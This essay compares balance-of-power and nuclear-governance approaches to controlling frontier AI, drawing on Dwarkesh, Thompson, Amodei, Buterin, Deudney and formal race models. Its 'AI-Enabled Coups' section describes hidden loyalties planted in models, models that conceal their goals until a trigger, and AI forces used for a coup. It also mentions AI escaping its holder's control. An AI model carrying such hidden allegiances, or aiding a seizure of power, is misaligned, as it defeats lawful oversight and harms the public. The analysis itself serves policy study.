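# Balance of power and nuclear governance as models for controlling advanced AI

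## The two models and the terms needed to compare them

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could give whoever controls it unusual military, economic and political power, and proposals for governing it often borrow from older ways of handling dangerous power. Some writers borrow from the balance of power, a condition in which no actor can dominate the rest because the others can resist it alone or together. They favour dispersed private control, in which many companies and individuals hold powerful AI so that they check one another and the state. Others borrow from the governance of nuclear weapons and argue that a technology capable of mass killing belongs under public control, meaning that a state or a body of states owns it, licenses it or commands it under law.

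Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by running training data through specialised chips, often for months. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Many developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and anyone with the hardware can run and alter the resulting open-weight model.

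### Three things called balance of power

The phrase "balance of power" covers several arrangements, and writers on AI switch between them. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a world with two poles, the United States and China. A few paragraphs later he calls for a "balance of power between AI firms and the state".

European diplomats wrote the balance of power between states into the Treaty of Utrecht in 1713. When one state grows strong enough to threaten its neighbours, they can arm or ally against it, though weak states sometimes side with the threatening power instead. No authority stands above these states, and each has a territory, a tax base and an army. The balance protects their independence but does not necessarily prevent war. AI could change which states are strongest. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75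 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, warns that an early lead could compound, since capable AI speeds up the development of better AI. The study separates two assurances that states might want from one another. One is that AI development will leave the overall balance roughly where it is. The other, more modest assurance is that the balance may shift, but no state's AI will undermine another state's nuclear deterrent.

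Separation of powers is the division of one government into branches that can block each other. *The Federalist No. 51*, a 1788 essay that historians attribute to James Madison, defends the proposed US Constitution on the ground that each branch will have both the means and the motive to resist the others. Its best-known line is "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition" (National Constitution Center text). Madison says the framers must first enable the government to control the governed, and then oblige it to control itself. His checks therefore operate inside a state that already commands most of the organised force in the country. A court that rules against a president has no troops and relies on officials to accept the ruling. Madison did think that "opposite and rival interests" could be useful in private affairs as well as public ones, and an advocate of dispersed AI could fairly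 quote him, but his worked example is the arrangement of public offices under a common law.

The term "dispersed private control" covers only competition between private holders. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defended such control in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, written during the AI company Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Department of War. His case against a government takeover depends on his forecast that AI will have "lots of competitive companies at each layer of the supply chain". He concedes that if a single entity could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might take over the world with them, that entity should not be a private company.

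Evidence about one of these arrangements is weak evidence about another. The United States and the Soviet Union got through the Cold War without a nuclear exchange, but they were two governments with known territory and forces that could survive a first strike. Their record doesn't show what five hundred companies and an unknown number of individuals would do with comparable power. American courts have restrained presidents, but through law that both sides accepted, and private AI holders would have no such law unless a state supplied it. Competition between firms gives customers alternatives, but that doesn't show whether it also restrains violence. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that analyses of attack and defence usually consider only two adversaries, whereas with many holders of unequal skill and different incentives, harm can come from how they interact.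 Likewise, the collapse of the European balance in 1914 does not prove that rivalry between AI companies would end in catastrophe.

### The layers of nuclear governance

Nuclear governance combines deterrence, treaties and domestic law. Nuclear-armed states restrain one another mainly through deterrence, which means preventing an act by credibly threatening unacceptable retaliation. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of their nuclear material and inspects it, work known as safeguards. Domestic law binds private persons through licences and criminal penalties. In the United States, as the journalist Derek Thompson notes, private companies are not allowed to build nuclear weapons.

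A proposal to treat AI like nuclear weapons can mean several things. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recounts that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, suggested an equivalent of the IAEA. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues drew on deterrence and described a scheme in which a state would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every field, because rivals could sabotage the attempt. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and finds the analogy used in all these ways and others. It also reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only once each had become vulnerable to the other. If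 that is right, the treaty rests partly on a balance of power, and the two models are not fully separate.

### Who builds frontier models, and how a model differs from a bomb

Companies build frontier AI, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, of which 87 came from industry, one from academia and the rest from collaborations and other bodies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The count comes from a hand-curated list that also includes models for their citations or historical interest, so it is only a rough guide to the frontier. Chip production is more concentrated, with a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricating almost every leading AI chip. Private companies therefore already control frontier AI, but these figures do not establish that control is dispersed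 among them. Public investment is also comparatively small. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of US government spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024.

The difference between nuclear weapons and AI models that matters most for control is that models are easy to copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Unlike a state that gives away a warhead, a developer that hands over a model still has the original. Disarmament is also harder, because inspectors can watch a warhead being dismantled, but a developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Ordinary training spreads copies and saved versions across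 many machines, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Publishing the weights makes control harder still because, as Klyman and Piliero observe, anyone who has them can cheaply remove the model's safeguards with a little more training.

An AI model also has many uses, and no clear line divides the peaceful ones from the rest. The same system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Nuclear inspectors have something close to such a line. Klyman and Piliero place it at enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing spent fuel into plutonium, neither of which an ordinary power reactor needs (a slight overstatement, since France reprocesses fuel for civilian use). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Thompson that AI is like a factory turning out cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. Dwarkesh instead compares AI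 with industrialisation, and concludes that governments should ban particular destructive uses, as they did with the weapons that industry made possible. Under either comparison, banning a model prevents beneficial uses such as drug discovery along with the harmful ones, whereas banning private warheads involves no such loss.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds two differences between nuclear weapons and advanced AI. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb, American and British aircraft fitted with paper filters collected the radioactive debris within weeks. Nothing comparable would reveal that a rival's AI had crossed some decisive threshold, and even its developers might take a while to agree that it had. The other difference is that nuclear security is essentially a matter of controlling people, while whoever holds a very capable AI must also control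 a system that might outwit its holder.

The analogy is closest in the scarce physical inputs that both technologies need. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips. But chips emit no radiation for a detector to find, and Hatz notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Control over chips is therefore strongest before a model exists and much weaker afterwards.

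### What a stabilising balance needs

A balance of power among AI holders would have to meet five conditions to be reliable. The holders must be roughly equal in capability, and independent of one another and of the state they are supposed to check. Each must control the systems it holds. Victims must be able to trace an attack to its source, and defence must not require vastly more resources than attack.

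A balance of power doesn't require exact parity, because weaker holders can combine against a strong one, but they need time to do so. No one knows how large a gap they could survive. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. His comparison is a forecast about countries, not a measurement of companies. If it is even roughly right, a lag that would hardly matter in most industries could cause a balance to fail.

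The number of AI companies is a poor measure of how independent they are. Companies that buy chips from the same foundry are all exposed if it fails. A government can also pressure many companies in the same way, and if they all yield, they do little to check its power. Dwarkesh, who wants the companies to stay private, lists some of the means of pressure: permits for the power plants that data centres need, antitrust enforcement, and contracts with the larger firms that an AI developer relies on for chips and funding.

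Control of one's own systems matters because a threat deters only if whoever makes it can also choose not to carry it out. If a company's model disobeys its instructions, or a thief copies the model's weights, the company has created a new attacker without helping to deter others.

The remaining two conditions depend on each other. The offence-defence balance is how much a successful attack costs compared with a successful defence. For nuclear missiles it strongly favours attack, since no state can count on stopping a large strike. Deterrence has still been possible because the victim would probably know who had fired and could fire back. Expensive defence is therefore tolerable where attribution is good and retaliation is possible. The dangerous combination is a weapon that is cheap, hard to stop and anonymous, and an engineered pathogen might be all three. Amodei thinks severe biological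 risks may prove much harder to manage than cyber risks, because the attacker has a strong advantage over the defender. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* holds that once AI has proliferated "the best defense against AI will be AI", and infers that more AI is safer. This is plausible for software, because defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers use it to exploit them. It is much less convincing for a disease, where defenders must also manufacture vaccines and get them to people. Whether AI favours attack or defence therefore probably has to be judged separately for each kind of threat.

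### What public control needs

Public control requires something inspectors can count, someone willing to enforce the rules, and limits on that enforcer.

Chips are the obvious thing to count for AI. The scheme Barnett analyses would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the few factories that make them. Counting chips is useful only while dangerous training needs a lot of them. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would, in two years, take about 11,000 at the low rate or 28 at the high rate. This uncertainty makes it hard to set the threshold. States would also have to accept verification, which means checking, without relying on a party's word,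 that it keeps an agreement. Barnett takes some encouragement from the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

An enforcer must be both able and willing to act. States keep many agreements because they expect to need them again, so Stratechery goes too far in calling international law "fake" because no body has the power to enforce it. Its warning is stronger for an AI treaty, because the temptation to cheat could be very great. Barnett likewise thinks that states would have to expect others to detect a violation and punish it, in the extreme case by military attack. Within a country, the government is already the enforcer, but it might not act against companies that its economy and armed forces had come to depend on.

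Madison's second task is to limit the enforcer, and advocates of private AI press this point hardest. Dwarkesh argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that a government could use them to block a model for criticising its tariffs. Amodei would still let the government stop the release of a dangerous model, but only on grounds of cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. He adds that the law must guard against political favouritism. The two men disagree about whether statutes and courts can hold an agency to that list when it regulates the technology that those in power will most want to control. They are closer on the underlying worry, since Amodei doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full charge of AI and wants checks on both. He would regulate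 today's models roughly as governments regulate aircraft, and reserve harsher measures for systems that come to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials".

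## The arguments for dispersed control and for public control

Advocates of dispersed control and advocates of public control both fear concentrated power. They disagree about who is more likely to end up with it, and about whether many holders of powerful AI could coexist.

### The case for dispersal

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain, favours dispersed control because of two fears, which he described in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The first is that AI that people fail to control might kill everyone, and he put the chance of an outcome that bad at 8 or 9 percent. The second is that putting all the power into one organisation to prevent this could create a world government that nobody can escape. He proposes defensive acceleration, which means speeding up the technologies that protect people, for instance against disease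 and cyberattack. He argues that a society with good enough defences can leave powerful technology in many hands and doesn't need a single ruler to control it. He returned to the theme in a December 2025 essay, "Balance of power".

The argument for dispersed control requires the many developers to stay roughly level, and Buterin is not sure that they would. He notes that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay fixed, so a developer that starts 10 percent ahead remains 10 percent ahead. If growth is faster than exponential, small leads widen, and this can happen abruptly. Suppose each AI's capability x improves at a rate equal to its own square, dx/dt = x², as might happen if better AI were also better at improving itself. Then x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t). A leader that starts at 1.1 and a follower that starts at 1.0 reach about 2.4 and 2.0 by time 0.5, a lead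 of 22 percent. By time 0.9 they reach 110 and 10. Nobody knows whether AI progress will follow such a curve. In Buterin's worst case, which is even more sudden, one developer makes a discovery that multiplies its computing power by, for example, a hundred, and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

By January 2025 he had added public controls to the scheme. Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that he favoured liability rules and, if necessary, a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing hardware, with international sign-off. One of the best-known plans for dispersed control therefore includes public control as a last resort, applied to the same chips that inspectors would count under an AI treaty.

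Dwarkesh argues for private control on different grounds. Set out in steps, his case is this:

1. AI resembles industrialisation, a general change in how the economy works, more than it resembles a weapon.
2. Free societies dealt with the dangers of industrialisation by restricting particular weapons and uses, and left the factories in private hands.
3. Many companies will stay competitive in AI, so no single one will hold a power that the state can't obtain elsewhere.
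4. Governments are no better qualified than companies to take charge of superintelligence.
5. The state should therefore ban destructive uses of AI, and limit its own use of it, without taking over the technology.

Dwarkesh's comparison with industrialisation is right about the range of AI's uses, but he draws more from the history than it supports. He denies that free societies claimed a right to requisition factories or dictate terms to manufacturers, but the same essay describes the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to keep steel and munitions plants running. Nuclear weapons, which he counts among the industrial products that societies learned to restrict, also fit his argument poorly. Governments restricted enriched uranium and plutonium as well as the use of bombs, because a ban on use is little help once somebody has a bomb and wants to use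 it. Punishing destructive uses works where the police can catch offenders and society can absorb the first offence. Most cyberattacks meet those conditions, but an engineered epidemic probably does not.

Jack Clark of Anthropic has suggested how regulation by product might work for AI. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking*, Thompson (2026) asked him why people in the industry use the nuclear comparison to argue for export controls and government attention, but never to argue against private ownership. Clark replied that Anthropic had spent years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the American stockpile, testing how much its models understood about nuclear technology. The company and the government can then keep that ability out of what the company releases. This answer is reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's machines, but poor for open-weight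 models, because their safeguards are easy to remove.

Dwarkesh calls his forecast of lasting competition his crux, but some people who share his hopes for dispersal don't share the forecast. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a laboratory or the AI itself. It recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, who wanted to take computing away from the owners of giant mainframes and succeeded because computers became small and cheap. AI has moved in the opposite direction, with developers spending more on chips, data and power to make models more capable, and the essay concedes that concentration could be the default result. It hopes that legislators and institutions will choose to spread the technology, even if doing so is less efficient. That is a more demanding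 programme than Dwarkesh's, because it cannot rely on the market to keep competitors roughly equal.

Even if Dwarkesh's forecast is right, competition protects people from only one danger. He estimates that having an AI model look at one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. He expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce the cost to $300 million two years later. If the leading companies refused the work, the government could run an open model or find a vendor that would do it. The competition that prevents a company from dictating to the state also prevents companies from restraining it. Dwarkesh had hoped that citizens might use AI to check the government as effectively as the government could use it to watch them, but he doesn't expect that to happen, because AI multiplies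 whatever power people already have and the state starts with the police and the army.

### The case for public control

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, starts from Amodei's remark in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If the comparison is accurate, Thompson argues, a company that controls frontier AI is building a base of power that might one day rival the American military, and no state able to prevent this would tolerate it. The company must therefore accept a subordinate place and let Congress and the president decide how the government uses its models, or the government will destroy it or remove its leader. Thompson grants that today's models are nowhere near strong enough to rival the military, and his argument concerns the trajectory that Amodei predicts. He made it when Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon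 use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who has long called for government oversight of AI, replies that Ben Thompson's argument treats a prediction as a prescription. Powerful actors may well crush their rivals, but it doesn't follow that they are entitled to, or that a company is wrong to resist. This objection is sound, though Thompson could support the prescription with his moral premise that nobody elected Amodei. Wiblin adds that a government that really feared private nuclear-grade AI would act against the whole industry and ask Congress for legislation, whereas this one punished a single company over contract terms. That point concerns the Pentagon's motives and doesn't affect Thompson's argument.

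The prediction is also open to doubt, because states have sometimes tolerated companies that took on powers of their own. Amodei cites the East India Company and the American corporations of the Gilded Age as cases in which companies captured the state or came to behave like one. A government that depends on a company may give way to it rather than act against it, and defenders of public control should worry more about this than about governments being too harsh.

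Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons manufacturer Anduril, makes the democratic argument for public control, which Ben Thompson quotes and endorses. Somebody has to decide what words such as "autonomous" and "defensive" cover, for example whether a weapon is defensive if it guards an aircraft carrier parked off the coast of a country that regards the carrier as a threat. Luckey argues that in a democracy, that person should be someone voters can remove. A supplier that writes such words into its contract and keeps the right to enforce them moves some of those decisions to its own executives, so Luckey concludes that the United States cannot accept such terms.

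According to Wiblin, Luckey's appeal to people who "believe in democracy" combines two claims. Few people dispute the first, that elected leaders should command the armed forces. The second, that a private company must supply whatever those leaders want or be ruined, describes China or North Korea better than it describes a democracy. Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans who thought AI companies should be able to limit the military's use of their products outnumbered those who would let the military use them freely by nearly two to one. The result weakens the claim that the restrictions defy the public, though it can't settle who has lawful authority.

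If the government has other suppliers, a company that refuses to permit a particular use decides only what it will sell, but a sole supplier's refusal amounts to military policy. Dwarkesh is hostile to the Pentagon's conduct, yet thinks he would have turned down Anthropic's terms himself as defence secretary. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut the military off from the Starlink satellite network during any war that Musk thought Congress had not authorised, and says no armed force could rely on equipment with that condition attached. He objects instead to punishing a company for declining to sell.

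a16z's *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from the venture capital firm, puts the worry about a sole supplier into a story. It is the middle of 1945, and the atomic bomb belongs to a private business, the McBombalds Corporation, which has two bombs ready. President Truman wants to buy them so as to avoid invading Japan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who runs the company, offers a demonstration over an uninhabited area but will not let the army bomb cities. Any bomb he delivers will contain a switch that disarms it near a population centre. The company will keep an arsenal of its own and can disable the switch whenever it likes. The essay admits that the right answer isn't obvious and that the government will not always be the best steward of a new technology. But it asks anyone who would deny the weapon to the government to explain who else deserves to have it.

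Now suppose that five other companies also sell atomic bombs. Truman can buy from one with no conditions, so McBombalds loses its veto. But the country now has six private nuclear arsenals, which few people would call an improvement. In his reply to Ben Thompson, Dwarkesh rejects the nuclear comparison on the grounds that AI is not purely a weapon and that several companies can build it. He presents these reasons as separate, but the second depends on the first, because having several companies is reassuring only to the extent that what they make is unlike a bomb.

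The story also assumes that someone must hold all the power, leaving only the question of whom to trust with it. Dwarkesh denies that anyone is qualified to steward superintelligence. Similarly, the Windows on Theory essay credits American success to checks and balances rather than to the quality of presidents. But neither explains what Truman should do about the bombs.

### Ben Thompson's case for open models

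The Stratechery article that tells Anthropic to submit also argues for spreading AI widely. It argues that if only closed models existed, their owners would hold unimaginable power. It also argues that a few responsible stewards could not keep the technology to themselves, because others have too much incentive to build it. Once AI has spread, people will need AI to defend themselves against AI, so the article concludes that open models are ultimately safer.

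The two positions are compatible if the aim is to keep any private party from rivalling the state. One company with exclusive control of a very capable AI might rival it, but a million people running the same published model would not, since none of them could dictate terms to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon could use the model too. On this reading, Ben Thompson favours dispersal among private holders because it keeps the government more powerful than any of them.

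But his case against Anthropic assumes that AI is much more dangerous. He illustrates what nuclear weapons do with the example that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If holding a powerful AI gives that kind of immunity, then publishing the weights would give the same immunity to every group able to run them. If it doesn't, Anthropic is an ordinary supplier with inconvenient terms, and the government has no need to break it. He could argue that older models should circulate freely while the state keeps command of the frontier. That policy would be coherent, but it would depend on the older models staying harmless, and he gives no reason to expect that they will if frontier models become as dangerous as he supposes.

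Ben Thompson is closer to a traditional balance of power when he writes about China. Chinese industry needs the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, which gives Beijing a strong reason to leave the island alone. He argues that if China were cut off from those chips, it would lose less by destroying the factories. If it also believed that AI was as important as nuclear weapons, it might prefer that nobody have AI than that only its rival have it. Amodei recommends the opposite approach. A coalition of democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members, deny them to adversaries, and gradually attract other countries by making membership worthwhile. The coalition is meant to secure a lead, but Thompson warns that a rival facing a permanent disadvantage may attack before the lead becomes decisive. This is an old problem with seeking superiority rather than balance, and it applies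 whoever owns the models inside each country.

### Where the opponents agree

Dwarkesh defends private ownership, but not by a sole holder with decisive power. Ben Thompson accepts that AI makes surveillance alarming, because many of the protections people thought they had came only from the labour it took to watch them, and he asks for new laws and stronger oversight. Dwarkesh reaches a similar conclusion. He says individual companies' courage can't solve the problem, since some vendor will always be willing to help, so a free society must establish through politics that its government may not use AI for mass surveillance and censorship. He compares this to the norm against using nuclear weapons that developed after the Second World War, even though his essay rejects the nuclear analogy. He objects to public ownership, but he relies on public rules as much as his opponents do.

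He admits he can't say what those rules should look like. Safety measures cost money and slow a company down, so each company has reason to skip them unless its rivals adopt them too. He concedes that regulation could help, but he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a bad government couldn't use to control everyone's AI.

Wiblin makes a related point in reply to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who mocked people for demanding government control of AI and then opposing it when it came. Residents who support letting their city's fire chief close streets for public safety could still object if the chief closed streets at random and demanded bribes to reopen them. Both camps would give the state some powers over AI and deny it others, so the amount of government control is a poor measure of what either camp wants.

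### A gun that can turn into a bomb

People who favour dispersal sometimes compare AI to private firearms. Armed citizens couldn't defeat a modern army, but they could make oppression harder. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that the comparison fails because a firearm gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power. The essay likens AI that can design new weapons or improve itself to "a gun that can turn into a nuke", because the power it gives its owner can grow.

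If that is right, dispersed control has serious problems. Defenders would have to stop every kind of attack, including kinds not yet invented, while an attacker would need only one that worked. Whoever struck first might win outright, so the competition would favour the most ruthless. Weapons might also change faster than others could form alliances against their owners.

A society could try to keep control of AI dispersed while stopping people from turning it into weapons. According to the essay, that would mean monitoring every place with enough computing power or manufacturing equipment to be dangerous. As both became more efficient, dangerous sites would get smaller and the monitoring would have to reach further into private life. Whoever ran the monitoring would also hold the power that dispersal was supposed to prevent. The essay mentions that many parties could share the monitoring,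 with encryption to stop any of them from abusing what they saw, but it gives no design.

The objection applies only above some level of capability. The same essay says that spreading today's open models probably makes the world safer, and its author would like broad distribution to continue until AI threatens humanity's existence. An advocate of dispersal can accept all this and still defend open models now, but can't treat their good record as evidence about models that could design a new weapon for anyone who asked. Buterin's defensive technologies would raise the threshold, perhaps by a lot, but they would have to work against biological attacks as well as hacking.

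The essay's remedy is much less convincing than its objection. It proposes that the safest arrangement might be for one person or a small group to have secure control of an obedient superintelligence. It argues that past tyrants did harm mainly because they were threatened, greedy or badly informed, and that a ruler with total security, limitless wealth and an honest adviser would have none of those problems and would probably grow kinder with time. The author estimates a 1 to 10 percent chance of very bad results. A reader replied in the comments that people who torture others for profit are what we ordinarily call evil, and that it is little comfort to learn they had a motive. Nobody could reverse this arrangement, and the support for it is thin. No ruler has ever had the security the theory requires, so history can't confirm it, and the author admits to having found almost no other close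 analysis of the question.

### A government that no longer needs people

Public control has a similar weakness, because laws restrain a government only while the people who carry out its orders are willing to obey the law. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. Dwarkesh recalls the East German border guards who did not fire on the crowds in 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false and did not pass it up the chain of command. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, examines what happens when AI systems replace such people.

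It describes three ways in which a leader might exploit the change. The simplest is to have the AI workforce obey the leader openly. In one of its scenarios, a country under military pressure buys robot soldiers and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if they conflict. Some of the robots will then carry out illegal orders. A leader might also keep the loyalty secret. The head of an AI company could instruct its AI engineers to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, and an army would eventually buy a model that had it. Researchers have already made models that conceal their goals until a chosen moment, though only as demonstrations. Finally, a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to design weapons, break into military networks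 or plan a conventional coup. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in barracks, so the group would not need to match all of a country's forces.

These are scenarios rather than observations. They assume that AI surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that armies and ministries have put it to work. Given those assumptions, the argument is hard to dismiss, because it holds even if the AI does exactly as it's told. A state could pass every law that advocates of public control want and still lose the means to enforce them against its own leader. Courts would then depend on whoever trained the AI systems that carry out their rulings.

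Private ownership does not remove the danger of a coup. Forethought regards the heads of AI companies as the most likely source of secret loyalties in AI systems. It thinks the danger is greatest when there is only one leading project, but still serious when several companies are comparable. It advises governments to avoid a single national project unless some other danger makes one necessary. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier and that no individual command enough military AI to stage a coup. Developers, it says, should train their models to refuse to help with a coup and have outsiders check for hidden loyalties. Most of these measures amount to applying the separation of powers to AI, within both the state and the companies.

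Amodei proposes similar safeguards. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use. Where the military uses them, he suggests that judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch, or that developers might train the weapons to respond to lawful authority and not just to the nearest commander. He would also stop agencies from buying bulk personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. He thinks anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government is using in the case. For companies, he points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the firm to its mission, and says the industry should go further.

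Each safeguard has to be in place before a leader wants to get around it. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to taking power, though it expects some, such as restrictions built into the technology, would be harder for one person to remove. An off switch controlled by a judge is useful only if the manufacturer installed it and nobody has disconnected it. So the scheme requires technically capable people outside the executive and the company who can inspect the systems and publish what they find.

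### Deudney's third position

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney describes an approach to security that fits neither camp. He draws on a long line of republican writers who held that a community is insecure under both anarchy, where no common authority exists and anyone may attack, and hierarchy, where a single master keeps order and nobody can restrain him. Deudney calls the alternative "negarchy", which Inoguchi (2008), in a review of the book, explains as an order that people create by restraining one another. Distance, mountains and the lack of advanced weapons can supply some of the restraint, but when technology removes these barriers, people have to build institutions to replace them. Deudney treats the founding of the United States as the main example, and he argues that nuclear weapons have extended the problem to the whole planet.

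On this view, a balance among armed rivals is too close to anarchy to be safe, and a world state is too close to tyranny. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, recounts that the first generation of nuclear reformers mostly wanted a world state but never found checks on it strong enough to trust. He argues that nuclear weapons have made states fragile, and that they need an arrangement that protects them from one another rather than a single larger state. He would have them form a union in which neither the members nor the union itself has deployed nuclear weapons. Members would dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them, at heavily protected sites that the others could monitor. Advocates often say this would "lengthen the fuse", since a government that wanted to use the bomb would first have to take the time to build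 one in view of the others. More than one authority in each country would have to consent to any use. States would make matching changes to their constitutions, and leaders who broke the rules would face personal criminal liability.

He also disputes that public ownership has put nuclear weapons under democratic control. He argues that it has made states more secretive and more monarchical, with what he calls despotic arrangements for deciding whether to fire. A government that took over frontier AI on the nuclear model could reproduce these problems.

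Deudney's proposals were designed for nuclear weapons, and some apply to AI better than others. Requiring several authorities to consent before military AI can act is close to what Forethought and Amodei recommend, and governments could adopt it at home without a treaty. Adding a delay before AI can be used would be harder. Deudney estimates that the world's fissile uranium and plutonium would roughly fill a high school gymnasium, and instruments can detect the material's radiation. But a government could restart a stored model as fast as it could start the chips, so any real delay would have to come from control of the hardware.

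Inoguchi admired the book but complained that it doesn't explain how the world would reach the arrangement it proposes. He asks how anyone would persuade the nuclear states to give up their weapons without the violence and domination that the theory is meant to prevent. In a later chapter, Deudney describes the arrangement in more detail and suggests that non-nuclear states could begin building parts of it among themselves. He also judges the present prospects for nuclear arms control to be dim. With AI, the leading states and companies would have to accept restraints while they still had a lead to protect.

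## What formal models say about many rivals

Whether many holders of powerful AI could coexist depends on how much danger each additional holder adds and how the holders treat one another. Formal models make the assumptions about both explicit, so readers can more easily see which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

### Nine holders or a thousand

Suppose that every holder of a dangerous technology has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that all n holders get through the year safely is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 percent, the yearly risk is about 0.9 percent with nine holders, the number of states with nuclear weapons, and about 63 percent with a thousand, although no single holder is more reckless. Nine holders would take fifty years to reach a cumulative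 risk of 36 percent, and a thousand would take less than six months.

Advocates of dispersal can reply that p would fall as the number of holders grew, because holders would deter one another and defend themselves. But for a thousand holders to be as safe as nine, p would have to fall from 0.1 percent to about 0.0009 percent. Deterrence works only on people who choose to attack. If half of p comes from accidents and from AI that escapes its holder's control, perfect deterrence among a thousand holders still leaves a yearly risk of 39 percent. Defence also works against accidents, and if it stops 99 of every 100 catastrophes, a thousand holders give a yearly risk of about 1 percent, close to that of nine undefended ones. Buterin's case for dispersal, which relies on defensive technology, is therefore stronger than one that relies on mutual threats.

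Rivalry could also raise p. Any two holders might come into conflict, and the number of pairs rises from 36 with nine holders to 499,500 with a thousand. The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful, because AI companies use similar methods and chips. If many models share a flaw, they will tend to fail together. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then lower than the formula gives, but a failure leaves fewer sound systems to contain the damage.

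### A race with a finish line

The formula takes p as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how p depends on competition. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

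Armstrong and his colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest if nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. It also adds a chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. More teams (n) and more enmity (e) increase the risk. A larger μ reduces it, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

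The table gives the risk of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

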